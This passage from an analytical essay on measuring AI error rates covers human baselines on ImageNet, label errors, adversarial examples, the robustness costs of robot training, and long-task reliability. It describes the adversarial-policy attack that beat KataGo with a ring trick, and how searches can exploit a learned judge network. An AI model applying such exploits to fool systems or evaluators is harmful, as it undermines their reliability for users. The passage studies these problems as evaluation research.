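He also criticizes the diagonal argument, although he agrees with its conclusion. Infinitely many errors require infinitely many possible inputs, but a real model accepts inputs only up to some length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. In theory, a training set could contain all of them. In practice, there are 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, too many to include, so this objection has no more practical force than the theorem.

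Bowen Xu disagrees with Suzuki and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Suzuki and colleagues prove a result about a fixed distribution, while Xu denies that real distributions stay fixed, and both can be right. But "inevitable" again means only that some errors will occur, whether one in ten or one in ten million. A language model that answers questions about Shakespeare will probably get much the same questions next year, while one that answers questions about the news will not. In an open world, an error rate describes performance at the time it was measured, so developers need to repeat the measurement.

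Bowen Xu thinks that people, like machines, have to generalize from limited experience, and he recommends accepting some hallucination as a normal part of intelligence. This version of the human-error reply doesn't justify tolerating as many errors as a particular model makes.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Critics have also used the theory of computation to argue that no machine could learn to behave like a person, even imperfectly. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that building human-like AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases in a practical amount of time.

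They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She needs to find a program of limited length that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance would. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, the program A must satisfy

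Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + a small margin

For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only a little better. Her method for finding the program is also allowed to fail most of the time. These requirements are so modest that a proof that nobody can meet them would be striking.

The proof starts from a problem that complexity theorists already believe to be intractable. Somebody receives random pairs, each a string of zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1, and must find out whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If Ingenia had a fast method of learning, she could apply it to these pairs and check whether the resulting program beats chance on new ones. If it does, the perfect program exists, and otherwise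 it probably does not. Her method would solve the problem, so if the problem is intractable, she cannot have such a method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in this argument. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but to solve the hard problem she would need one that works on any pairs, including pairs that look nothing like human behaviour. The proof shows only that the second kind of method cannot exist. That is much less surprising, and computer scientists have broadly known it since Valiant's work in 1984.

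To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the labels of ImageNet photos". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, though neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey, a task that needs only an average and a comparison.

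He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. No known method is fast on every list, but the problem is easy if each condition involves at most two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list. Human behaviour likewise has a great deal of structure. Chess moves follow the rules of the game, and natural photos have regularities that convolutional networks suit particularly well.

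Guerzhoy writes that van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that their proof covers only distributions from which a computer can quickly draw samples. He answers that this restriction excludes too little. It still allows the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data so that the result is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and nobody has shown that such data occur naturally in human behaviour.

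A defender might say that people can carry out almost any procedure, including a scrambling one, so human behaviour does contain problems that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper and the examples include their working, learning may become much easier. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the machine will fail, but so would a person without it.

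The objection seems right, because the ImageNet version of the proof leads to a conclusion that experience contradicts. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts such arguments by the limits they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed. Guerzhoy argues only that no one has proved that machines cannot learn to behave like people, and does not claim that they can. He lists what a repaired proof would need, beginning with a precise definition of "human-like".

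### Harmful changes are common, but chance rarely finds them

Random noise seldom causes the errors that attack software can find. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how often it does on four collections of pictures. They used attack software to look for a small change to each picture that would produce a wrong label. When the software found one, they made 2,000 random changes to the same picture, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the successful attack.

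The next table gives their results for test pictures. The last three columns show how many of the attackable pictures the network got wrong after at least one of the 2,000 random changes.

| Pictures | Attack succeeded | Random, up to 2 times as large | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
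| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, first network | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, second network | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

Nine in ten CIFAR-10 pictures had a small change that would cause an error. But on more than 99.8% of those pictures, 2,000 random changes up to twice as large caused no errors. The chance that any single random change would cause an error was even smaller. On the three collections of small pictures, errors were no longer rare when the random noise was up to ten times as large as the attack. Even noise of that size seldom caused an error on ImageNet photos, which contain far more pixel values.

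Sutton and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of dimensions. Near a roughly flat boundary between two labels, the probability that a random change crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. Adding random noise during training did little to remove the weakness and made the networks less accurate.

An error rate on ordinary photos gives these harmful changes almost no weight, which suits a wildlife camera that nobody wants to fool. But unlike random noise, fog, rain and a dirty lens change many pixels in a coordinated way, so a developer has to test for them separately.

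### A robot trained for the worst case

Preparing a system for the worst case can also make it perform worse at its usual task. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network receives distance readings from a laser scanner and chooses among seven commands, such as "stay", "forward" and "left backward".

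The researchers trained four versions of this network. The first learned from examples in the ordinary way. The other three also had to guarantee that they would never choose a forward command when the scanner showed something within 20 centimetres ahead. The guarantee covered a larger set of possible readings in each successive version. All four versions then drove through the same seven test scenarios, including a narrow hallway and a route around a table.

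| Training | Correct commands on held-back examples | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Guarantee, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Guarantee, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Guarantee, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network did best, although Lechner and colleagues found altered scanner readings that made it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it. The other versions were immune to this attack, but they failed in situations the robot actually met. At the first two levels, they failed only while the robot was moving forward, in situations close to those the guarantee covered.

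A second network recognized hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. After ordinary training, it misclassified two gestures over seven scenarios. It also made two errors after training against changes of 1 step per pixel value. After training against changes of 2 steps, which are too small for people to see, it made 18.

This was one robot in seven scenarios, so the difference between seven successes and five could easily be luck, but the drop to zero could not. A year later, Lechner and some of the same colleagues tested newer training methods on simulated driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), they report that the newer methods helped a little, but that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude". Certified image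 classifiers have improved since then, so the balance may have shifted.

But counting completed scenarios treats all failures alike. If the guaranteed versions failed by stopping too early and the ordinary one would fail by hitting somebody, a buyer might reasonably prefer a guaranteed version even though it completes fewer routes.

### What a fair test requires

An error rate is a good basis for a decision only if each kind of input appears in the test about as often as it will in use. The two wildlife classifiers in the first section had true error rates of 0.1% and 30%. If testers collected equal numbers of all five kinds of panda photo, they would measure 20% and 60%, because the altered photos would make up a fifth of the test instead of a thousandth. Testers who know how often each kind occurs in use can correct for this by weighting the results.

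The testers also need to weight errors by how much harm they do. Suppose one robot stops too early on 20 of every 1,000 trips, and another runs into a person on 1 of every 1,000. The second has the lower error rate. But if an early stop counts as 1 unit of harm and a collision as 10,000, the expected harm per trip is 0.02 units for the first robot and 10 for the second.

Finally, there have to be enough tests. Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty:

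(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a machine passes n random tests without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n. For a classifier that labels 10,000 random photos correctly, that limit is about 0.03%. A single failure in the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The rule shows how little a short test can prove. For the robot's seven scenarios, 3/n is too rough, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 35% on its error rate, even if the scenarios had been a random sample of its work. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its automated driver is no deadlier than American drivers, whose rate is one death per 100 million miles.

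These limits hold only for independent tests of an unchanged system. Ten thousand frames from one video of the same panda are closer to one test than to ten thousand. If the developers correct the network after each failure and retest it on the same photos, a final run without errors proves very little. They need new photos to measure the corrected network's error rate.

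## How is human-level performance measured when people make mistakes?

To compare a machine's error rate with people's, a developer needs a human baseline, the measured score of a stated group of people on the same task. The choice of group matters a lot, because "human-level" can refer to any of these:

- the average participant, such as an online worker
- a trained expert
- the best individual anyone has tested
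- a panel whose members vote on each case or discuss it
- "someone solved it", where a task counts as within human reach if at least one or two people got it right

Which people a machine should be compared with depends on the use. *Making AI Meaningful Again* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that for many purposes a machine should be at least as reliable as a qualified subset of people, because average performance is not good enough. *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* (Clark and Clark, 2019) suggests using the average error rate of the top five specialists as the benchmark for reading X-rays.

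### Human error on handwriting

The measured human error rate can vary even for one group and one simple task. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, describes a 1991 comparison of neural networks with people on handwritten digits collected by the US Postal Service. In three experiments, the human error rate was 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%. A program that misread 2% of the digits would have been more accurate than people in two of these experiments and less accurate in the other. The collection's test set has 2,007 digits, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is about 20 digits.

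The human error rate also depends on the material. People find some of the postal digits unrecognizable, but they can read essentially all the digits in MNIST, the later standard collection. A much harder set dates from 1959, when two engineers at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits at a resolution of only 12 by 12 pixels. When other researchers later tested people on the scans, the people got 15.7% wrong on average. The researchers' best program got 31.7% wrong, so it was far below human level, but they also concluded that the scans were too coarse and that a useful set would need at least 20 by 20 pixels.

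### Where the 5.1% on ImageNet came from

The best-known human baseline in image recognition is an error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet. It comes from a yearly competition in which programs had five guesses per photo, chosen from 1,000 labels. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) tested people under the same rules. They built a web page that showed a photo beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category.

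The 5.1% error rate comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who described the test in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. He practised on 500 photos and then labelled 1,500 test photos at roughly one a minute. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 competition, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same photos.

A second annotator practised on only 100 photos, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 5.8% of those photos wrong. GoogLeNet was therefore worse than one trained person and much better than the other. Both people labelled 204 of the photos, and for all but five, at least one of them was right. Counting a photo as correct when either person got it right gives a human error rate of 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9% on those photos.

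Many of the human errors came from unfamiliarity with the categories rather than poor eyesight. About a quarter of Karpathy's errors occurred because he didn't realize the right category was on the list. Another 37% involved fine distinctions, mostly between kinds of animal, and ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues expected that more practice or help from specialists would reduce both kinds of error.

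Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) and claimed the first published result to surpass people on this challenge. The difference from Karpathy's 5.1% is two or three photos in 1,500. With a sample of that size, his error rate has a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so the result could not show that the network was better than even him. The researchers cautioned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since machines still failed on objects that people recognize easily.

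The claim got wide media attention, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives the error rate of "a trained human" as about 5%. It names ResNet, a later network with an error rate of 3.57%, as the first to beat that rate.

### Five people and a better answer key

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a more careful measurement. They first replaced ImageNet's answer key, which gives each photo a single label. Under that key, a program that answers "keyboard" for a photo of a desk with a keyboard on it may be marked wrong. Three of the researchers checked 182,597 answers that 72 networks had given for 40,683 photos, and marked each as correct or incorrect. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the standard ImageNet test photos they checked. Allowing five guesses had partly hidden this problem, but it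 also made some distinctions trivial, since a program could, for example, guess all five of ImageNet's kinds of turtle.

Then five of the researchers trained for about two months. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge. Each labelled 2,000 photos, making one guess per photo, and a guess counted as correct if it matched any of the photo's correct labels. Half the photos came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that other researchers had built by nearly the same procedure. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. "Objects" leaves out photos of animals and other living things.

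| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five people | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Average of the five | 95.2 | 94.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Highest of the five | 97.3 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Best network | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

On the original ImageNet photos, the best network of 2020 scored slightly above the average of the five people but below the best of them. In the other three columns, it scored below all five. People's scores hardly changed on the newer photos, while the network's fell by about six points, so even a small distribution shift can change whether a machine counts as human-level. All five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the networks of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy first appeared.

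This is a demanding expert baseline. The typical labeller spent 36 hours on the 2,000 photos, and few people would do that unless the study were their own. Three of the five had also seen the test photos while preparing the answer key. They waited six months before training, and the two who had never seen the photos also did better than the network, though one of them only narrowly. The best person's lead over the best network on the original photos is not very secure either. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 27.

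AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* treats human performance as a range. This fits the evidence better than a single score, since the scores of five people with the same training varied by more than five points.

### What if the answer key is wrong?

ImageNet's labels came from about 49,000 online workers. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the workers judged whether a proposed label fitted each photo rather than choosing a label themselves, and they did not know what the other categories were. A worker shown a husky with the label "malamute" may well accept it.

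In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) looked for labeling mistakes in ten widely used test sets. Software picked out suspicious labels, and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

Suppose that a test has 1,000 photos and that the key is wrong on 33 of them. The table compares three imaginary machines.

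| | Truly correct answers | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A is always right | 1,000 | 100% | 96.7% |
| Machine B makes the same 33 mistakes as the labellers | 967 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Machine C is wrong on 20 other photos | 980 | 98.0% | 94.7% |

Machine A loses a point whenever it is right and the labeller was wrong. Machine B is the least accurate of the three but gets the highest score. A real network could end up like B, because developers often train it on labels from the same kind of worker, and it can learn those workers' habitual mistakes. The labellers themselves would also score 100%, because the key consists of their answers, so no machine could beat them.

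Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the networks' ranking, presumably because the wrong labels had lowered all their scores by about the same amount. Wrong labels matter more when a very accurate machine is compared with perfection or with a fixed human score. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports a review of the remaining ImageNet errors of a few top networks, which scored about 97% with several labels allowed per photo. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers missing from the answer key, but 40% were obviously wrong to the human reviewers.

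An answer key can also contain information that the people taking the test lack. Many of ImageNet's dog labels come from text posted with the photo, often by the dog's owner, who knows the breed without having to judge it from the picture. This makes the dog labels unusually good. It also lets a network become better than people at recognizing breeds, which it couldn't do if the right answer were whatever most viewers thought.

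For some questions, it is doubtful that an answer key makes sense. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine tests for language models, on subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility. On average, their answers agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they agreed with the key only 45% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The key labels one such remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," as unsupportive, but people gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. A language model that matched the key on 95% of these questions would probably have learned the opinions of whoever wrote the key, though its score would make it seem far better than people at understanding people.

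### Errors that nobody could avoid

Some inputs do not contain enough information to determine the correct answer. Shankar and colleagues show a photo of a shore that is labeled "lakeshore", though the photo does not show whether the water is a lake or the sea. Error that even the best possible judge cannot avoid is called irreducible error, or Bayes error.

Suppose that of all the photos that look just like this one, 60% show lakes and 40% show seas. The best policy is always to answer "lakeshore", and it is wrong 40% of the time. If such photos make up 5% of a test and the rest are clear, the irreducible error is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. In general, for a right-or-wrong loss,

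Irreducible error = Σ p(x) · (1 − probability of the most probable label for x)

with the sum taken over all inputs x. No training can get a person or a machine below this level on average, though a lucky run of guesses might on a short test. A score of 98% on this test would be as good as anyone could expect, and a demand for 99% would be unreasonable.

Irreducible error differs from an error in the answer key because it can occur even when the key is correct. Someone who had stood on the shore would know that the photo showed a lake, even if the photo alone was ambiguous. Testers can lower the irreducible error by supplying more information, such as where the photo was taken, or avoid it by accepting both labels, as Shankar and colleagues did. A system that is allowed to abstain can also mark the photo as ambiguous.

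The irreducible error for real photos can't be calculated because nobody knows the probabilities in the formula. Engineers often use the lowest error rate of human experts as an estimate. Clark and Clark go further and treat human error as roughly the limit for a trained machine. They had people read MNIST digits shrunk from 28 by 28 pixels down to as little as a single pixel, hoping to use the readers' errors to predict the image quality a machine would need.

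The estimate is reasonable for digits, which most adults read expertly, but on other tasks human error can be well above the irreducible error, because people may overlook information in the data. Landgrebe and Smith mention a network that found a connection between patterns in the retina and risk factors for heart disease. On a task like that, a human baseline doesn't show how well a machine could do. Expert performance shows only that the irreducible error is no higher than the experts' error rate.

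Human failure on a photo excuses a machine's failure only if the photo doesn't contain enough information to answer correctly. If people fail because they can't tell two breeds of terrier apart, the photo may still contain enough information for a machine to do so.

### Above one human bar and below another

Whether a model reaches human-level performance on ARC-AGI-2, a current test, depends on which human standard is used. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that the people who took it averaged 60%, but that each task was solved by at least two people. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its newest flagship model in the model's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. That score is well above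 the human average but below the 100% that the people achieved collectively.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 95.0%, which the company reported itself, is far above the average test-taker's. It is below the 100% bar set by counting every task that at least one person has solved. Whether the model has surpassed people on this test therefore depends on whether it is compared with the average test-taker or with everyone's combined results.

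People who average 60% individually can solve every task between them when their results are pooled. If ten people try each task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.8%. Real groups would do less well because real tasks vary in difficulty, but adding people can only raise the pooled score. Anyone who reports a "someone solved it" bar should therefore report how many people tried.

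The pooled bar also compares many people with one machine. A fairer comparison would pool the machines too, and the ImageNet results make that possible. For 1,990 of the 2,000 photos that Shankar and colleagues used (99.5%), at least one of the five people was right. For 1,973 of them (98.7%), at least one of the 72 networks was right, so people were still ahead, but by less than one percentage point.

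The pooled bar can show that a task is possible, which rules out irreducible error and a badly wrong answer key. It is little help in deciding whether a machine should replace a worker, because no employer can hire whichever person gets each case right. To decide that, the employer needs the error rate of the people who do the job now.

### What would a sound human baseline require?

Hardt and Recht complain that many researchers treat "human accuracy" as whatever number comes out of an improvised test on some set of people. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) propose recommendations and a checklist for reporting such tests. The examples above suggest that a report should at least state who the people were, how many took part, how they trained, how long they had, and where the right answers came from. With that information,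 a reader in 2015 would have known that "human-level" on ImageNet referred to the performance of one man who had practiced on 500 photos.

Shankar and colleagues recommend accepting every correct label, giving separate results for dogs, other animals and objects, and repeating the test on photos from a slightly different source. Separate results are especially valuable because a network can match people's average score by doing better on terriers, even if it misidentifies cups and nails that people get right.

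In *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, George (2017) calls "human-level performance" meaningless as researchers usually report it. He gives the example of a program that played the video game Breakout at a supposedly human level. It played much worse after a change as slight as a different screen brightness, which caused people no noticeable difficulty. He would reserve the term for tests in which a machine learns from few examples, copes with data unlike its training data, and handles new questions or tasks. These conditions are sensible for a claim about intelligence but too strict for a post office that only wants to know whether a machine misreads fewer digits than its clerks.

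Hardt and Recht raise a more basic objection, that comparing machines with people takes the task for granted. In the United States, many reformers want statistical models to replace or assist judges in predicting which defendants will fail to appear in court. Defendants often miss court because they lack transport or childcare or cannot get away from work, and a court could help with those problems instead of jailing the people it expects to stay away. A study could measure whether the model or the judge predicts better, but even superhuman prediction would not show whether helping defendants is a better policy than jailing them.

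Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level machines, which are right as often as people are, from human-like machines, which also reproduce people's uncertainty, disagreements and pattern of errors. To test whether a machine is human-like, they recommend collecting answers from a large enough sample of people and keeping the spread of opinion instead of reducing it to one label. If 70 people in 100 find a joke funny, a human-like machine's answers should reflect that 70-30 split.

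They note, though, that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive where a correct answer exists, as in mathematical proof and protein structure prediction. This seems right, and developers already act on it when they choose whose behaviour to copy. Landgrebe and Smith observe that the makers of self-driving cars in effect try to imitate the better driving habits of mature women rather than those of teenage boys.

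## When does a low error rate hide an unacceptable risk?

A machine can make fewer errors than people on a fair test and still be too risky to use. The test may be too short to include a rare disaster, or somebody may later pick inputs that make the machine fail. Some jobs require thousands of correct steps in a row, so even a low error rate per step can make failure likely. If many organisations use the same model, one fault can affect all of them at once.

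### Rare disasters

The blog post *Humans are very reliable agents* estimates that American drivers make one fatal error in about 10 billion decisions. That is a reliability of 99.99999999%, or ten nines. The post gives eleven nines, which would mean one error in 100 billion, and its percentages for airline pilots and military shooting accidents also have one nine too many.

The slip hardly affects the argument because the gap between drivers and machines is so large. The post cites text generators from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that were about 99.997% reliable. They failed about 3 times in 100,000, which is about 300,000 times the drivers' rate.

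The post's guess of 100 decisions per mile matters more. If only one decision per mile could kill somebody, drivers would make one fatal error in 100 million such decisions, and the ratio would drop to 3,000. The comparison also counts every bad output from a text generator but only those driver errors that kill somebody.

Readers of the post objected that drivers correct most of their wrong decisions with another decision. Suppose drivers make one wrong decision in every 1,000. At 100 decisions per mile, they would make a wrong one every 10 miles, or 10 million for every death. Nearly all of these cause no harm, because the driver steers back, another driver brakes, or the lane is wider than the car.

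Some of the credit therefore belongs to engineers. One reader recalled tests in which people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because they could too easily give an extreme input by accident. Another pointed out that surgeons made surgery much less deadly over many years with better tools, procedures and training.

This weakens the claim that people are naturally reliable, but it doesn't strengthen the case for giving a machine the same job. Roads and operating theatres have developed around the mistakes people make, and they may give no protection against other kinds. Suppose an automated driver makes only a tenth as many mistakes as a person, but often fails to detect that anything is wrong, so that one mistake in 100,000 is fatal. In 100 million miles it would make a million mistakes and kill ten people, ten times as many as human drivers kill over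 that distance, yet a developer who counted only mistakes would judge it ten times better.

The number that matters is deaths per mile on real roads, which, by the 3/n rule, takes hundreds of millions of miles to measure.

### An opponent who picks the inputs

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it.

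The attacking program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

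KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

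People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attacker then lost almost every game. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two more. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network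 with a transformer. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
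| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 search steps.

A hobbyist who uses KataGo to study her own games can reasonably ignore this risk, because her positions come from ordinary play, where KataGo's record is as good as ever. The defences also made attacks harder. One attacker that started afresh against the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacks impractical.

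For a fraud filter or an identity check, the error rate on ordinary inputs is a much less useful guide to risk, because the people with the most to gain from a mistake can change the inputs. Pointing out that humans also make errors is a weak defense here too. In Go, a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack after a short explanation, whereas the Go program KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after a year and a half of extra training.

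### A judge that a search program tries to please

The opponent can also be an automated search. Many AI systems generate many options and use a trained network to pick the best one. The blogger Zack Davis argues that the network can be right on virtually all natural inputs and still be unsafe in this role, because the search may find highly unusual options on which the network behaves quite differently.

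Suppose a network judges business plans and gives top marks to a terrible plan one time in a million. Someone who shows it ten plans by ordinary entrepreneurs has a one in 100,000 chance of seeing such an error. But suppose a program generates a billion plans and returns one that the network gave top marks. About 1,000 terrible plans will have top marks. If only 10 plans are excellent, and they get top marks too, the program will return a terrible plan 99% of the time, even though the network's error rate is still one in a million.

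A stronger search makes this problem worse. A program that can calculate which changes raise the score, as attack software does with photos, doesn't have to rely on chance to find an error.

Davis concludes that developers may be able to remove these faults with better methods and more computing power. In the "wormholes" experiment described earlier, the changes that fooled hardened networks also changed what people saw, which suggests that hardening can bring a network's answers closer to a person's. In another experiment, on a network hardened to read handwritten digits, the smallest changes that altered its answer looked sensible to people, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7.

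But to harden a network, developers need a list of permitted changes and a correct answer for each changed input. With photos, they assume that a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. They can't make a similar assumption about business plans, because a small change can ruin a plan. They could ask people to judge the altered plans, but this is slow, and a plan designed to impress the network might also impress the people.

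Another reply is that image generators learned to draw realistic faces from examples, without anyone listing what a face needs. But drawing a typical face only requires imitating the examples, while a search for the best plan leads away from them. If a developer trains a judge on a million video games played by pressing buttons at random, probably none of the players got past the first difficult enemy. The judge will then have learned nothing about the later levels, which a program searching for a high score will soon reach.

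### Long tasks

If a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes 100 steps without an error with a probability of

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The probability of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 0.00004. A system can therefore have excellent accuracy per step and still nearly always fail at the whole task.

Error correction changes this. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers, and started a new conversation for every move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position.

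The system generated answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. It made no errors in the entire run.

If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the right answer with probability

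1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The next table applies this to a model that gets 99% of single answers right.

| Lead required | Errors per move after voting | Chance of completing 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on short answers was closer to one in 1,000, so a lead of three votes was enough.

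The formula assumes that the same question doesn't keep producing the same wrong answer. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected from independent errors, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers removed some of these repeated errors. If the model had preferred the wrong answer 60% of the time on even one move, voting would have raised the chance of error on that move from 60% to 77%.

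The run shows that errors need not build up when someone can divide a task into small steps, supply the method and describe the exact situation at each step. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether the model could carry out a known method. An engineer designing a new product has no list of steps to vote on, and several of her later steps may depend on an early judgment that nobody can check for months.

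### How reliable is a model with a 16-hour time horizon?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, testers run a model about eight times on each of many tasks, mostly in software, and find out how long skilled people take on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

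METR's 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026, was at least 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon fell to 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the excitement over the larger number because a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance. He noted that there were no figures for 95% or 99%.

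Estimating such figures from the ones that exist is risky. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a model has the same chance of failing in each successive minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

success rate = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

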